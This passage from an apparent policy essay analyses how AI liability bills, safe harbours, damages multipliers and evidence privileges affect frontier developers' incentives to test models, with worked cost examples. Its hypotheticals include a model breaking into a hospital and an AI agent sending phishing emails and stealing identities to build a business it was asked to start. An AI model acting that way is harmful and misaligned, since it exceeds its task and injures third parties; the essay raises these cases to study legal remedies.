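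Lawmakers can reduce the problem of narrow tests by letting someone other than the developer choose them. Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Two other bills in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would rely on independent verification organisations. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing might be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five frontier developers.

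Outside testing reduces a developer's incentive to avoid testing more than a small fine does. If someone else will find the danger anyway, the developer has a reason to find it first, while it can still fix the model quietly. The problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take 18 months to come into effect, much longer than OpenAI took to get from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

### Making ignorance no defence

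A legislature can instead make developers liable whether or not they knew of a danger. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would do this for the worst harms. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Their developers would be strictly liable for any of the following, in a single event or over any 12-month period:

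- at least 100 deaths
- serious injury to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- at least $1 billion in property damage.

Victims could sue, alone or in class actions, without proving carelessness or a defect. A developer could not defend itself by saying that the model had acted on its own. A developer that had released the model's weights would stay liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions.

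The hospital in the running example might not qualify. One injured patient is far below the threshold, and a court might not consider an attack on one hospital a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The 12-month rule would help if the same model had attacked many hospitals. Otherwise the hospital and the patient would have to rely on existing law, which the bill leaves in place.

The bill encourages testing mainly by making cases easier for victims to win. In the earlier calculation, a strictly liable developer was better off testing once victims of untested models won more than 39% of the time. Victims could well win more often than that if they no longer had to prove a defect, although they would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

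A more serious difficulty is that the thresholds confine strict liability to disasters so large that some developers could not pay for them, which weakens the reason to test. The biggest developers could pay for $1 billion of damage but perhaps not for $100 billion. Weil suggests that federal law could combine liability with compulsory insurance. Insurers would have to pay the claims, so they would want to see test results before setting a premium, and developers would have to test to get a good rate.

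As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the SAFE AI Act draft has no such threshold. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That seems to cover a model that breaks into the hospital while collecting data for an innocent user, but it fits much less well when the user ordered the attack. Celeste Maloy, a Republican, sponsors the bill with two Democrats. According to a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), states could adopt stronger protections.

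Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, along similar lines. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and it sends phishing emails and steals people's identities to do so. The victims would have to show that this would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, whatever precautions it had taken.

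SB 358 could encourage developers to share what they find. A developer might escape this form of liability by warning a deployer about a dangerous tendency, because the warning would make the harm foreseeable to the deployer, but the developer would need to have tested to give a useful warning.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would not go as far. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, it would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim allowing individuals, classes of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general to sue developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, and developers could not use contracts to limit their liability unreasonably. Opponents say uncertainty about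 liability could deter start-ups, while supporters reply that companies now evade responsibility because the law is unclear.

The bill would settle whether software is a product, but it would not make developers responsible for every danger they did not test for. Claims about design and warnings would probably still not cover a danger that only an unusually inventive test could have found.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that senators were also negotiating broader liability rules in September 2026, and that negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies in a draft that would override state AI laws. If the duty of care included a duty to test, and victims could sue for a breach, it would give developers much the same incentive to test as an ordinary negligence rule. Victims might be worse off if it replaced stronger state rules or if only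 the government could enforce it.

Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that some senators would go further and make developers and users criminally liable for misuse of advanced models. Serious crimes usually require proof of what the defendant knew or intended, so this could make knowing about a danger much riskier than it is in a civil case. An executive who might go to prison for releasing a model known to be dangerous has a strong reason not to read the test results. The doctrine of wilful blindness partly addresses this. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, the US Supreme Court treated defendants as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine would cover an executive who cancelled a test for fear of the result, but not one who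 had never thought of running it.

### Extra damages for not looking

Ramakrishnan proposes a more direct solution, which is to make a developer that loses a lawsuit pay more if it had failed to investigate. He offers legislatures four options:

- **Undiscovered incidents.** The developer pays penalties or extra damages if it did not discover and disclose the harmful incident. In a milder version, it pays them only if it took no reasonable measures to do so.
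- **No independent evaluators.** The developer pays extra if it had not employed competent, credibly independent outsiders to investigate risks of the relevant kind periodically.
- **Personal liability.** After a catastrophe, the directors and officers of a developer that had no such evaluators must compensate the victims themselves.
- **A rival's precaution.** After a catastrophe, the developer, its directors and its officers face extra liability if a comparable developer used a safety precaution that could plausibly have prevented it.

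The first option mainly concerns noticing harm after it happens, so it would reward monitoring more than testing before release. The second most directly affects the decision to test.

Suppose a developer can avoid the extra damages by hiring an independent evaluator to run the test, for the same 2 as before. Under strict liability with imperfect proof, not testing costs 7 and testing costs 7.8. If damages double when a developer loses without having used an evaluator, not testing costs 14, and the developer tests. Any increase above about 11.5% would be enough, because it would raise the cost of not testing above 7.8. In the negligence example where victims of untested models win only 25% of the time, not testing costs 5 and testing costs 6, so the increase would have to exceed 20%. Both increases are modest compared with the double or triple damages that American statutes often award.

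The method fails when the original liability is very small. A developer that is liable only for dangers it knew about pays nothing if it never tested, so doubling its damages has no effect. An attack with a downloaded model, which may leave no records, creates nearly the same problem. If victims of such attacks won 5% of the time whether or not the developer had tested, not testing would cost 1. Testing would be cheaper only if the extra damages exceeded twice the compensation, and even then the developer would leave out a safeguard that cost 20, because it would save only 4.5 in damages.

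A damages multiplier also adds no deterrence for a developer that could not pay for a disaster, because the developer can already lose everything it has. Ramakrishnan's third option avoids this problem by putting directors' own money at risk. Directors could not pay for the disaster either, but the prospect of losing their houses might make them more careful than the prospect of the company's bankruptcy would. Insurance covering this liability would weaken the effect, so a legislature might have to restrict it.

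Developers could try to satisfy the second option cheaply by hiring a friendly evaluator for a narrow test. Ramakrishnan's wording would help a court reject such a test, because it requires the evaluator to be competent, credibly independent and looking for the relevant kind of risk. A developer that paid only for a biology test would still owe the extra damages for a hacking attack. Independence is harder to judge because many evaluators have ties to the developers.

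The fourth option would let one careful company raise the standard for the rest. If one developer ran long hacking tests and its rivals did not, the rivals could face penalties after a catastrophe that such tests could plausibly have prevented. Developers would not face penalties for skipping a precaution that no developer used, even an obvious one.

Ramakrishnan doubts that any of this would be enough, especially for dangers that nobody understands yet. He would therefore require developers by law to look for risks, and would give government officials or independent experts the power to check that developers do it properly.

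### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a developer from liability if it meets certain conditions. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes it as immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. Companies with less to fear from lawsuits can be more open about what they find in testing.

*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, considers two ways developers could gain protection from liability. They could accept a central regulator, or they could meet best practices set by the industry or a standards body. Under the second approach, a start-up that trusted its own methods could ignore the best practices and rely on insurance. Ball sees drawbacks in both approaches, because politics can distort a regulator's work and courts tend to weaken limits on liability over time.

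How finding a dangerous capability would affect the legal protection matters most to a developer deciding whether to test. Three American bills differ on this.

Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the **RISE Act** in June 2025, and Congress has not passed it. It would protect developers from liability for errors their model makes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the specification that governs the model's behaviour, and tell professionals about the model's limits. The protection would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

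A developer that made a dangerous finding would keep its protection as long as it updated its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant way the model fails. This gives developers a good reason to disclose findings but no reason to look for them. A developer could also keep its documents secret and accept ordinary liability. The bill would make no difference to the hospital attack, since an outside break-in is not an error in a professional's work.

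**SB 813** is a California bill that State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with support from Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent oversight of AI. The original version would have had state-approved private organisations certify models, and certification would have helped developers defend against claims for injury and property damage. That version did not become law.

Certification would give developers a reason to run the certifier's tests, but it might also discourage them from running any others, because a certifier that heard about a new danger could withdraw the certificate. Certifiers that compete for developers' business may also be tempted to set weak requirements. The state could withdraw its approval from certifiers that do this, but it might not find out until after a disaster.

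**SB 3444**, a 2026 Illinois bill, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", including 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would have applied only if the developer had published its safety protocol and a transparency report, and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Legislators instead sent the governor SB 315, which has no comparable protection.

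SB 3444's exception for recklessness would have made it legally risky for a developer to know about dangers in its model. A developer that found a serious danger and released the model anyway might have lost its protection, but it would probably have kept that protection if it had never looked for the danger. The required reports would have limited this problem only if they had to include real tests. The bill would have covered roughly the same disasters as the Future of Life Institute's bill, but with nearly the opposite effect.

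The earlier figures show how much the conditions matter. Suppose that a developer without protection is strictly liable and that victims win 35% of the time if it never tested and 90% if it did. Complete immunity under four different conditions would then have these effects:

| The developer is immune if it | Cost of not testing | Lowest cost with testing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes a report, whether or not it tested | 0 | 2 | Doesn't test |
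| Tests, whatever it finds and does | 7 | 2 | Tests and ignores any danger |
| Tests and finds no danger | 7 | 7.8 | Doesn't test |
| Tests and fixes any danger it finds | 7 | 2 + 20% × 20 = 6 | Tests and adds the safeguard |

In the second row, the developer keeps its immunity whatever happens, so it spends 2 on testing but leaves the danger it finds in place, and other people bear all of the expected harm of 20. In the third row, immunity has no value because the developer gets it only when its model is harmless and there is no liability to be protected from.

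Only the last condition gives the right result, and the margin is small. If victims of untested models won less than 30% of the time, developers would again pay less by not testing. Someone also has to decide whether the developer has fixed the danger, which is close to the question juries answer in negligence cases. A certifier could decide this before release, while the developer can still act on the decision. But if the certifier wrongly found the danger fixed, the hospital would have no claim against the developer.

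The expected harm that remains after the safeguard is 2, and the victims would bear all of it. Haykel's third approach, a fund that pays victims regardless of fault, could cover this harm. If every developer paid the same fee, the fund would give none of them a reason to test, so the fee would have to depend on how well each developer had tested and dealt with the dangers it found.

Not all frontier developers want general immunity. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses one developer's blueprint, which accepts liability for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The Institute regards liability as the part of the blueprint that would give the other obligations consequences, but notes that the developer left legislators to write a workable standard.

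### Protecting test records

A more limited protection would leave developers liable but keep some of their test records out of court. A few existing legal rules protect records in this way, but none fits AI testing well.

Some courts have recognised a privilege for "self-critical analysis". In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to let a plaintiff see the minutes of staff meetings reviewing patients' care, reasoning that doctors would not criticise each other frankly if their words could end up in a lawsuit. Many other courts have rejected the privilege or kept it narrow. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), a federal appeals court ordered a company to give an injured seaman the minutes of a ship's safety committee, reasoning that companies have many other reasons to review safety before an accident, including the wish to avoid lawsuits.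 A developer's hacking test before release is that kind of review, so the developer cannot count on the privilege.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence restricts the use of later safety measures as evidence. If the developer adds a stricter filter after the attack, the hospital cannot use the filter to prove that the developer was careless or that the old design was defective. The hospital can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a better filter was feasible if the developer disputes that. The rule doesn't cover a filter added after the test but before the attack. Courts have also generally not extended the rule to investigations. In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopter* (1986), a federal appeals court allowed evidence of stress tests that the manufacturer had run after a crash. California's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability claims.

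Congress has sometimes gone further. Under the *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act* (2005), hospitals can send reports about medical errors to approved safety organisations, and the analysis stays confidential. Patients' medical records remain available, so victims can still find out what happened. In aviation, no one can use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident in a lawsuit for damages, but its investigators' factual reports are usually admissible. Pilots who report their own unintentional violations to a system run by NASA can often avoid penalties from the aviation regulator, although victims can still sue.

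The closest precedent may be a federal law on roads. When Congress asked states to list their most dangerous junctions to qualify for funding, states worried that the lists would help crash victims sue them. Congress then barred plaintiffs from obtaining or using information that an authority compiles for this purpose. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a case about a fatal crash at a junction that the county had sought money to improve. Under the ruling, plaintiffs can still get information that another agency, such as the police, collected for its own purposes.

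Closing records can help victims as a group if it leads to a test that would not otherwise happen. In the earlier calculation, keeping the victims' success rate at 35% after a test reduces the cost of testing from 7.8 to 6.7, so the developer tests. The expected harm then falls from 20 to 2. Victims recover only 0.7 of the 2, but they bear 1.3 instead of the 13 they would have borne without the test.

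Closed records hurt the people whom a model still injures, because more of them lose cases they should have won. They also weaken a developer's reason to fix what it finds. Suppose a safeguard costs 50 and would reduce the expected harm from a dangerous model from 100 to 10. If victims win 90% of the time, the safeguard saves the developer 81 in damages, so the developer buys it. If closed records reduce victims' chances to 35%, the safeguard saves only 31.5, and the developer leaves it out. Secrecy would also deprive other developers and the public of what they now learn from lawsuits.

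Privileges may not produce much extra testing either, since the states that protected environmental audits saw no clear increase in auditing. A legislature that tried one for AI could follow the medical and aviation laws and protect opinions but not facts. The developer might then be able to withhold its discussions of what a result meant, but the hospital could still get the test logs and have its own experts run the model again. This would protect engineers who write frankly about a danger, but it would do less for a developer that feared the result itself, because the jury would still hear about the six break-ins.
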